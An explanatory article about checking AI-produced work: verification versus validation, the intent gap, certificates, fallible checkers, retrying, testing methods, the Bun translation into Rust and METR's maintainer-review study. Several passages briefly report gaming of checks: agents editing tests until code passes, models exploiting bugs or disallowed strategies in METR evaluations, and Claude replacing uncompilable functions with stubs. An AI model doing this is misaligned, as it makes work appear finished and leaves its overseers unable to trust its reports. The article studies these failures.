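# Checking AI-produced work: is it correct, and is it what was wanted?

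## What does it mean to check an AI's work?

Checking a piece of work means examining it and then accepting or rejecting it. AI-produced work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof, a market report or the results of an experiment. The checker, meaning whatever accepts or rejects the work, may be the person who asked for it, a colleague, a small test program or another AI system. The problem is older than AI. Anyone who has hired a builder has had to accept or reject work that they did not do and perhaps could not have done, and software engineers had terms for the problem decades before AI systems began writing programs.

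Engineers divide checking into verification and validation. Verification means checking work against a stated requirement. Validation means checking that the requirement, and the work that meets it, match what the person wanted. Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, summarized the difference in two questions that engineers still repeat. As quoted in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, they are "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

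Suppose a clinic orders a program that lists every patient who has not come in for twelve months. Even if the list is exactly what the clinic ordered, it will include patients who have died, and the clinic will send them reminders. The program would pass verification because it meets the requirement, but fail validation because it doesn't do what the clinic needed. A tester can verify the program from the requirement alone, without meeting the clinic's staff, whereas validation involves going back to them repeatedly. Teaching notes from BYU (Brigham Young University) list prototypes, frequent builds for users to try and usability tests among the activities of validation.

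The clinic's written requirement is a specification, a statement of what the work must do that is precise enough to check the work against. The clinic's intent is what it wanted, including conditions nobody stated, such as leaving out patients who have died. The intent gap is the difference between what a person meant and what the specification requires or the finished work does.

### One request, two correct programs

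Even on a very small task, a program can be correct and still not do what was wanted. In *Intent Formalization*, an article from Microsoft Research, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Neither program has a bug, and only the person who made the request can say which result they meant. Someone cleaning a mailing list would want one copy of each address, while an auditor who distrusts any serial number that appears twice would want both entries removed.

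A language model, an AI system that turns a written request into text or code, has to choose an interpretation or ask. According to Lahiri, a typical model returns the program that keeps one copy. A human programmer might have known the project or asked the client, but the model relies on patterns in its training data. The auditor then receives code that runs and looks right but leaves the suspect serial number in the list.

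A specification would have exposed the mistake. Lahiri's specification for the auditor's reading has two conditions: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output. A machine can test both. The output [1, 2, 3, 4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input, and [1, 3, 4] passes. An author in a hurry might have required only that no number appear twice in the output, which is a weaker condition. The table below compares its results with those of the two readings.

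| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | If the user wanted one copy of each | If the user wanted repeated numbers gone | Weak check: no number twice in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | right | wrong | passes |
| [1, 3, 4] | wrong | right | passes |
| [ ] (an empty list) | wrong | wrong | passes |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | wrong | wrong | fails |

Passing the empty list is a false acceptance, because the list is wrong on either reading. The opposite error, false rejection, is failing work that is right. A test that requires [1, 3, 4] in that order would reject [4, 3, 1], which is a false rejection if the auditor doesn't care about order. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones, so an unsound specification leads to false rejections and an incomplete one to false acceptances.

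A complete specification is hard to write even here. Lahiri's two conditions for the auditor concern only which numbers are present, so they also accept [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate. No sensible program would return that list, but if two careful lines about a five-number list can leave a gap, so can the much longer specification for a payments system.

A checker can often tell whether a *program* is right by comparing it with an oracle, a source of right answers such as a sheet of worked examples or an older program that everybody trusts. For the specification itself, Lahiri argues, there is no oracle "other than the user". A more capable model may guess the user's meaning correctly more often, or may ask, but somebody still has to confirm the guess. People can often do that much more easily than they can write a specification. The auditor who sees [1, 2, 3, 4] on the screen,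 for example, will spot the 2 at once. Tools such as TiCoder use this ability by showing the user sample results and asking for a yes or a no.

### The work, the process and the system

"We checked it" can refer to the finished work, to how the AI system produced it, or to the system itself. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Checking the finished work means running the function on some lists, reading it, or proving something about it. If the function returns the right list for every input, it is correct, whether it was produced by a person, a model or chance.

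Checking the process means looking at how the AI system produced the work. The system may have edited the tests until its function passed them, opened a customer database to find sample lists, or copied code whose licence forbids the use. The function itself may not show any of this, so the checker needs the action log, which records the commands, tool calls, messages and results that led to the work. The process can matter even when evaluators only want to measure ability. When METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the score depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted results that the model had reached by exploiting bugs or using disallowed strategies (METR, 2026).

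Checking the system means asking what a model can do, or tends to do, across many tasks. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tried it on five tasks. METR mainly wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own AI research. METR says it did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning roughly whether a model pursues the aims people intend for it. The results on five tasks also could not show whether any particular program Claude Opus 5.5 later wrote could be relied on.

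A model's average success rate is of little use in judging a single piece of its work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between an hour and a half and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knows only that the model succeeds on roughly half of such tasks knows very little about whether the program on her desk works. Following the rules doesn't guarantee a correct result either. The model that kept one copy of each number may have broken no rule and touched no file that it should have left alone, but it still gave the auditor the wrong list.

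### Agents, and the length of a task

The distinction between work and process matters most for agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal, with little or no human input between steps. It is a language model run by a second piece of software called a scaffold. The model reads the task and proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text.

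By contrast, the coding tools of 2021, which Lahiri describes as autocomplete, suggested a line or a small block at a time. The programmer looked at each suggestion before accepting it, and knew what the previous line was for. Agents now write, test and debug whole features. Lahiri says the human has moved from author to supervisor, and to passive consumer where people accept code with little or no review, a habit known as vibe coding.

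Longer tasks are harder to check because they produce more output and because the agent has to settle more questions that the request left open. Suppose a job contains forty ambiguities like the remove-duplicates one, and the agent reads each correctly 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors. It will get all forty right in only about 45 per cent of jobs (0.98 to the fortieth power). A person who checks after every step can catch a wrong reading before the agent builds on it, while a person who checks only at the end has to find it among all the later work that depends on it.

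A team can't easily divide up the reading either. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task, because a thousand people could each take one. A reviewer who arrives at the end of a long task doesn't know what was tried, and presumably has to recover some of that knowledge from the log.

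METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how long these tasks have become. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve for each AI agent that relates its chance of success to the time the people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

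The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the individual horizon values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

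A twelve-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a reviewer may receive more than a day's worth of expert work within a few hours.

METR's tasks are also unusually easy to check. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them, which leaves little room for an intent gap. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when graded holistically than when scored by algorithm. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks.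 In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Figures from real workplaces are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents, working alone, succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He may well be right, but if an agent fails at more than half of its tasks, whoever has to accept the work needs to find out which ones, and only some failures are as obvious as a program that crashes.

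Meanwhile, the volume of AI-produced work is growing. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports. In June the company's figure, for code merged into its codebase, was over 80 per cent, according to Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution" or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human retouching. It adds that the 90 per cent figure comes from internal records, and that Anthropic warns in the filing that outsiders have not verified several of its metrics. Anthropic also has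 a commercial interest in the figure, because it sells Claude.

According to the same filing, the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, which matters more for checking than the share does. Engineers at Anthropic now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, but they would need more than 45 times the hours to read all of that code as closely as they read code in 2024. Claude already does some of the reviewing. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the working time of OpenAI's agents at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

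This leaves three questions. How can anyone establish that a piece of work is correct, meaning that it meets its specification? How can anyone establish that it is what the person wanted, when only that person knows and may not have said? And who will do the checking, when agents can produce work faster than the available people and tools can reliably examine it?

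## When is checking easier than doing, and what does a passed check show?

Some work is much easier to check than to produce, so an unreliable AI system can still be useful for it. The consultant's essay *Automation and Validation* points out that a system could be very valuable if it is right nine times in ten and its user has a way to find the errors. How much effort that takes depends on the task.

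### Certificates

Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) won't find one until the twenty-third, 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is information that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm it with far less effort than finding it took. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the factors or know how they found them. With numbers of several hundred digits, the multiplication still takes a computer a split second, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difference, and *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that the security of the internet does too.

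A filled-in sudoku is its own certificate, since the checker only has to look for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A solution to a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rate of change, can be guessed, because substituting it into the equation shows whether it works. A mathematical proof is also a certificate, because although it may take years to find, the reader only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

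Certificates are harder to find for claims that something does *not* exist. A single input can prove that a program has a bug by crashing it, but can't prove that the program is free of bugs. Some claims of this sort do have short certificates. Suppose a workshop has 12 hours for sawing and 12 for painting, and wants to make as many pieces of furniture as possible. A table takes two hours of sawing and one of painting, a chair takes one of sawing and two of painting, and an AI system proposes making four of each. Every piece takes three hours in total and the workshop has 24, so no plan can yield more than eight pieces, and there is no need to check the alternatives. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites certificates of this type, which mathematicians call dual certificates, as a case where checking is easier than solving.

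When there is no certificate, a consistency check may catch some errors. For example, an accountant can confirm that the money going into a set of transactions equals the money coming out. Correct accounts always pass this check, but accounts can also pass when every payment went to the wrong person.

### Work that is as hard to check as to produce

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again. Understanding someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Checking may even take longer than doing. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

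A language model can write a long report much faster than anyone can check it. Tracing 200 factual statements to their sources at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts web search among the easily checked tasks, because a user can click on a link to see whether the model invented it. But clicking only shows that the page exists. Someone has to read the page to know whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

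Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome before the event, and even afterwards a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If a forecaster gave rain a 70 per cent chance and the day stayed dry, the forecast may still have been good. Only a long run of forecasts will show whether events the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

A reviewer can check a software design against its listed requirements, but whether the system will be easy to change in three years depends on what its owners will want to change. The reviewer also can't tell whether another design would have been better without working one out. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because any layperson can quickly see whether it is working properly. This is true of posting a photograph, but a layperson can't see whether the site would survive a hundred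 times as many users or whether strangers can read private messages.

It is harder still to check that nothing was overlooked. If an AI system reviews a contract and flags three risky clauses, the client can read those three, but somebody has to review the whole contract again to confirm that there is no fourth. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay from an internet forum, applies the point to household goods. It expects that close research into almost any of them, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, would reveal defects worth paying to avoid, which the buyer missed because they didn't know what to look for. Manufacturers then have little reason to fix them. This is a belief, not a measurement, and the goods presumably still work. But a client with a plausible report that leaves out something important is in much the same position as the buyer.

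Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a program. Writing these is worthwhile when they will be used many times, as when a teacher marks thirty scripts or a company trains a model on a million attempts. For a one-off job, writing them may take as much work as doing the job.

### The verifier's rule

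Wei's essay also makes a prediction, the verifier's rule (or "law", in his title): the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will end up solving every easily checked task that has a solution within reach. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei lists five conditions that make this work well:

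- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- The checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale. One task it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer.

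Sudoku meets the first four conditions, and Wei notes that averaging passes and failures over many examples can satisfy the fifth. Factoring meets them equally well, yet no AI system is known to factor the numbers used in RSA. Factoring would be a counterexample if the rule were not limited to tasks that are "possible to solve". Nobody can say in advance which tasks those are, so the rule predicts less than it seems to.

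The rule fits the harder cases better. Good engineers disagree about software designs, so there is no agreed score to train on. A program can count the citations in a long report and an AI judge can grade its style, but neither score closely tracks whether the report is correct. If the task is to find everything, an attempt that misses the same things as the checker gets full marks.

A forecasting model can't get quick feedback on questions about next year, but a company can train it on thousands of questions about last year, as long as the model hasn't already seen the outcomes. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that a trainer can check only with privileged information, such as competition mathematics with an answer key. Training with an answer key may make a model good at a task while its users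 still can't check its answers, because they have no key for new questions.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because few people were measuring progress on the tasks where the rule predicts it will be slow.

### What a pass is worth

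Few checkers are as dependable as multiplication. Suppose a checker accepts 95 per cent of right work and 10 per cent of wrong work. The share of errors in the work it accepts depends heavily on how often the producer is wrong.

Suppose a checker accepts 95 per cent of right work and 10 per cent of wrong work. If an AI system delivers 1,000 pieces of work and gets 70 per cent of them right, the checker accepts 665 of the 700 right pieces and 30 of the 300 wrong ones, so 4.3 per cent of the accepted work is wrong. On harder tasks the same system may get only 10 per cent right. The checker then accepts 95 of the 100 right pieces and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 48.6 per cent of the accepted work is wrong. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second it receives three times as much wrong work and one-seventh as much right work.

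Let *p* be the share of the work that is right, *t* the share of right work that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong work that it accepts. The share of accepted work that is right is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by *t*/*f*, which is 9.5 for this checker, so odds of 7 to 3 become about 22 to 1 and odds of 1 to 9 become roughly even.

Real checkers are often worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of measured error rates, reports that one language model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also reports that a much stricter checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. The table applies the formula to these rates.

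| Checker | *t*/*f* | Wrong among accepted, if the producer is right 70% of the time | If right 10% of the time | If right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (95% and 10%) | 9.5 | 4.3% | 48.6% | 91.2% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 2.5 | 14.7% | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 30.4 | 1.4% | 22.8% | 76.5% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects two in five right answers, but a pass from it is much stronger evidence that an answer is right than a pass from the language model. This is usually a worthwhile trade-off when another attempt is easy to generate. The 2.0 per cent figure probably makes AceMath-7B-RM look better than it is, because the wrong answers in that measurement were artificial corruptions rather than a model's natural mistakes.

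The table also assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same when the tasks or the producer change, but Zhou and colleagues found that they don't. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On harder problems, the checkers recognised correct solutions less often. Without a certificate to check, they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1 per cent of the false rejections on hard mathematics problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution.

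Stronger producers were right more often, but their errors were harder to catch. The checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models contained contradictions, while those from strong models followed consistently from an early mistake. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right solution, a pass would multiply the odds that a Qwen3-32B solution was right by only 1.2. These models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the percentages will have changed, but the pattern may well remain because producers have improved along with checkers.

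### Retrying until something passes

An AI system that fails a check can try again, and developers often automate this. Suppose 1 per cent of its attempts are right, and the checker accepts 95 per cent of right work and 10 per cent of wrong work. Then 0.95 per cent of attempts are right and accepted, and 9.9 per cent are wrong and accepted. It takes about nine attempts on average to get an accepted answer, and that answer has only about a 9 per cent chance of being right. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that chance. If the checker accepted no wrong work but still accepted 95 per cent of right work, a hundred attempts would produce an accepted right answer about 62 per cent of the time.

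*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when a system makes *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted results at random, its success rate is at most *N* times *f* lower than it would be with a checker that never accepts wrong work. If *f* is one in a thousand, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point, so false acceptances make little difference in a short run. In a long run, the success rate reaches the limit given by the formula above. If a system is right on 1 per cent of attempts, *f* must be about one in a thousand for nine in ten accepted results to be right.

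Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. The HumanEval benchmark's standard tests served as the fallible checker, and a much larger hidden set of tests served as the oracle. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no number of retries would have let those models match GPT-4o's accuracy.

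The share of false acceptances also rose with the number of attempts, even though one attempt has no effect on the next. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the system is right on 70 per cent of attempts at 500 easy tasks and 1 per cent of attempts at 500 hard ones, with the same checker as before. After one attempt at each task, 16 per cent of the accepted work is wrong. If the system retries until every task has an accepted result, 48 per cent is wrong, because most of the hard tasks had no accepted result after one attempt and now have a wrong one.

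The study also gave one point for a right program, nothing for giving up, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this part of the study, even if computing was free. At high enough penalties, it was best not to try at all. Breaking even with a four-point penalty requires 80 per cent of accepted work to be right, and the checker in the example reaches that only if the producer is right on at least about 30 per cent of attempts. The models date from 2024 or before, so their exact numbers are out of date, but the ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong work. A system that learns to exploit the tests would lower the ceiling further.

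### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between what models can produce and what they can recognise as correct, though researchers define it in different ways. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Mind the Gap* as the improvement a model gets by filtering its answers with its own verdicts on them. On trivia questions the improvement was less than one percentage point for every size of Qwen-2, though the largest answered 41 per cent correctly. The largest version solved 9 per cent of four-by-four sudokus unaided, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller versions gained nothing and couldn't reliably check a sudoku, although that is easy in principle.

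In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use "generation-verification gap" for right answers that a model produces but a checker fails to pick out. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer every question in four benchmarks 100 times. The first answer was right 68.4 per cent of the time, and the most common answer was right 72.2 per cent of the time. At least one of the 100 answers was right 91.9 per cent of the time, so a perfect checker would have reached that score.

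Their system, Weaver, recovers most of the difference by combining 33 weak checkers, some of them AI judges and the others reward models, which developers train to score answers. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave only 69.1 per cent, partly because an average counts bad checkers as much as good ones. Weaver turns the scores into votes to accept or reject, drops the least useful checkers, and weights the rest by their estimated accuracy. It estimates that accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the checkers. It needs right answers for only 1 per cent of the data, which it uses to estimate how often the producer is right. Weaver reached 87.7 per cent, within 4.2 points of the perfect checker.

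The estimate assumes that the checkers err independently, but AI checkers often share errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra checker helped less than the last, because the checkers had the same biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on a competition set where few of the attempts were right. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of the "right" answers among a hundred attempts will be lucky guesses. In mathematics, too, scoring by final answer gives credit to some faulty work. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers with faulty reasoning were more common on harder benchmarks, and that making more attempts did not eliminate them.

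A model checking itself does much worse. In the Weaver comparison, self-checking scored 66.9 per cent, slightly below taking the first answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise found little gain from self-checking on any kind of task, and often a larger gain from using a checker from a different model family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on five datasets of questions about medical images and found that the checkers accepted 71.0 per cent of wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

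Getting better at producing work does not necessarily mean getting better at checking it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not by itself improve its checking, even on the same task, but training it only to check did improve its solving.

For facts, the gap between checking and stating depends on how much training a model has had on them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more training. That qualifies the near-zero result on trivia from Song and colleagues, although the two measures differ. Song's models sorted their own guesses, while Davidson's mainly judged answers supplied to them. After retraining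 on a changed fact, the models in Davidson's study stated only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new when asked to check them. Such a model may well confirm an out-of-date figure when a user asks it to check one.

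## What do tests catch, and what do they miss?

Programmers mostly check code by running tests. A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. A test suite is a collection of tests, and a program passes the suite only if it passes every test. Running a suite usually takes so little time that a programmer can repeat it after every change.

SWE-bench, a benchmark built from repairs to real open-source software, uses tests to judge a model's changes to existing code. Each problem starts from a fault that a user reported (an issue) and a developer fixed through a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers accept or reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that a model's repair must pass. One set fails on the old code and passes once the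 fault is fixed. The other passes before and after the developer's repair, so it catches repairs that break something else. The model sees the issue and the old code, but not the tests.

Passing tests show only that a program gave the expected results on the inputs tested. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, gives a formula for the chance that tests miss a fault. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs and the tester picks *k* inputs at random, the chance that every test passes is (1 − ε)ᵏ. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. The tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

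Testers can improve those odds by choosing awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a negative price, but they have to think of those inputs first. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a search routine in Java's standard library that had a fault for nearly a decade. The routine found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum can exceed the largest number the routine can store, and the tests never used a list that long.

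More tests do catch more errors. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks that Stroebl and colleagues used, about a third of the solutions that had passed now failed. Other researchers used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and exposed 92 wrong repairs.

### Stronger forms of testing

In property-based testing, the tester writes a condition that every result must meet, and a tool checks it on hundreds of random inputs. Take a function that splits a restaurant bill. A tester who tries £90 between three people gets £30 each and sees nothing wrong. If the condition is that the shares must add up to the bill, the function fails when the tool tries £100 between three, because three shares of £33.33 leave a penny unpaid. The tester didn't have to think of that case. However, a function that charges one person the whole bill meets the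 condition, so the tester needs another condition about fairness.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and checking for crashes. A fuzzer might give a calendar program the date 99/99/0000, or a file with thousands of opening brackets and no closing ones. More advanced fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches and create variations on the inputs that reach new parts. Nobody has to supply expected results, because a crash is almost always a fault. But a fuzzer that only checks for crashes won't detect that a calendar puts every appointment on the wrong day.

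Differential testing compares two programs that should behave alike, usually an old one and its replacement. A company replacing its payroll software can recalculate last year's payslips with both versions and investigate every difference. The old program serves as the oracle, so if both versions make the same tax error, the comparison won't reveal it. Some differences will be old errors that the new program corrects, and a person has to recognise them.

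Mutation testing checks how well a test suite detects errors. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the suite to see whether any test fails. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and its tests try orders of £20 and £80. If the tool changes "at least £50" to "more than £50", both tests still pass, so the suite can't distinguish the right rule from the wrong one. Adding a test with an order of exactly £50 fixes this. Mutation testing can't reveal a rule that the programmer left out, because there is no code for the tool to change. If the shop meant to exclude overseas orders and nobody programmed that, the program can still pass a suite that catches every mutation.

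### Translating Bun

A large test suite lets people give an AI system a job whose results nobody could check by reading. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

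In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of the model working at once. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

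Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. Willison (2026) points out that they could act as a conformance suite, a set of tests for whether a program meets a standard. Claude worked through the failures one by one, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The whole suite eventually passed on every platform, including 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux.

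Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. He had reason to check because, by Bun's own account, when Claude's task was to get all the code to compile, it had replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs, which are placeholders that don't do the work.

After the suite passed, users and developers still found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. The team had fixed all of them by July. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of the Zig code carried out a step and checked its result. The Rust compiler keeps the matching line in the debugging version but removes it from the version that users receive, so the step never happened there, and live page updates broke for some web developers. Claude had also left a temporary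 number in the code, which cut the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests evidently never exceeded the new limit, but real projects did.

The test suite had missed many bugs in the old version of Bun too. By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could still reproduce in the last Zig release. Passing the suite therefore meant that the new Bun matched the old one in the cases the tests covered.

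Sumner also had at least two separate copies of Claude review each change, and they caught code that compiled cleanly but would have released the same memory twice. After the translation, the team began fuzzing the parts of Bun that read code and data files, and 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. Prisma, whose hosting service runs on Bun, tested the new version on the memory leaks and connection failures it had suffered with the old one, and found that it handled them perfectly. Bun's developers also borrow tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace, and the August release added 1,517 of them (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

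Translation is unusually well suited to testing. The new program had to do what the old one did, and years of tests already covered much of that behaviour. Someone who asks for a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and often no tests either.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

Maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept, so they care about more than whether it works today. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing maintainers' decisions on whether to accept code with test results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for fairness. Four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The main analysis covered 95 problems and five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

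The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches (code changes) that their projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent.

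After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. The unadjusted difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for disagreement between reviewers.

The tests wrongly passed some of the rejected patches, which didn't solve the reported problem, contained bugs or broke other code. Other rejected patches worked, but their code was too verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

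To check whether the maintainers were being too strict, METR counted a patch as a success if they rated it more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. METR also calculated time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

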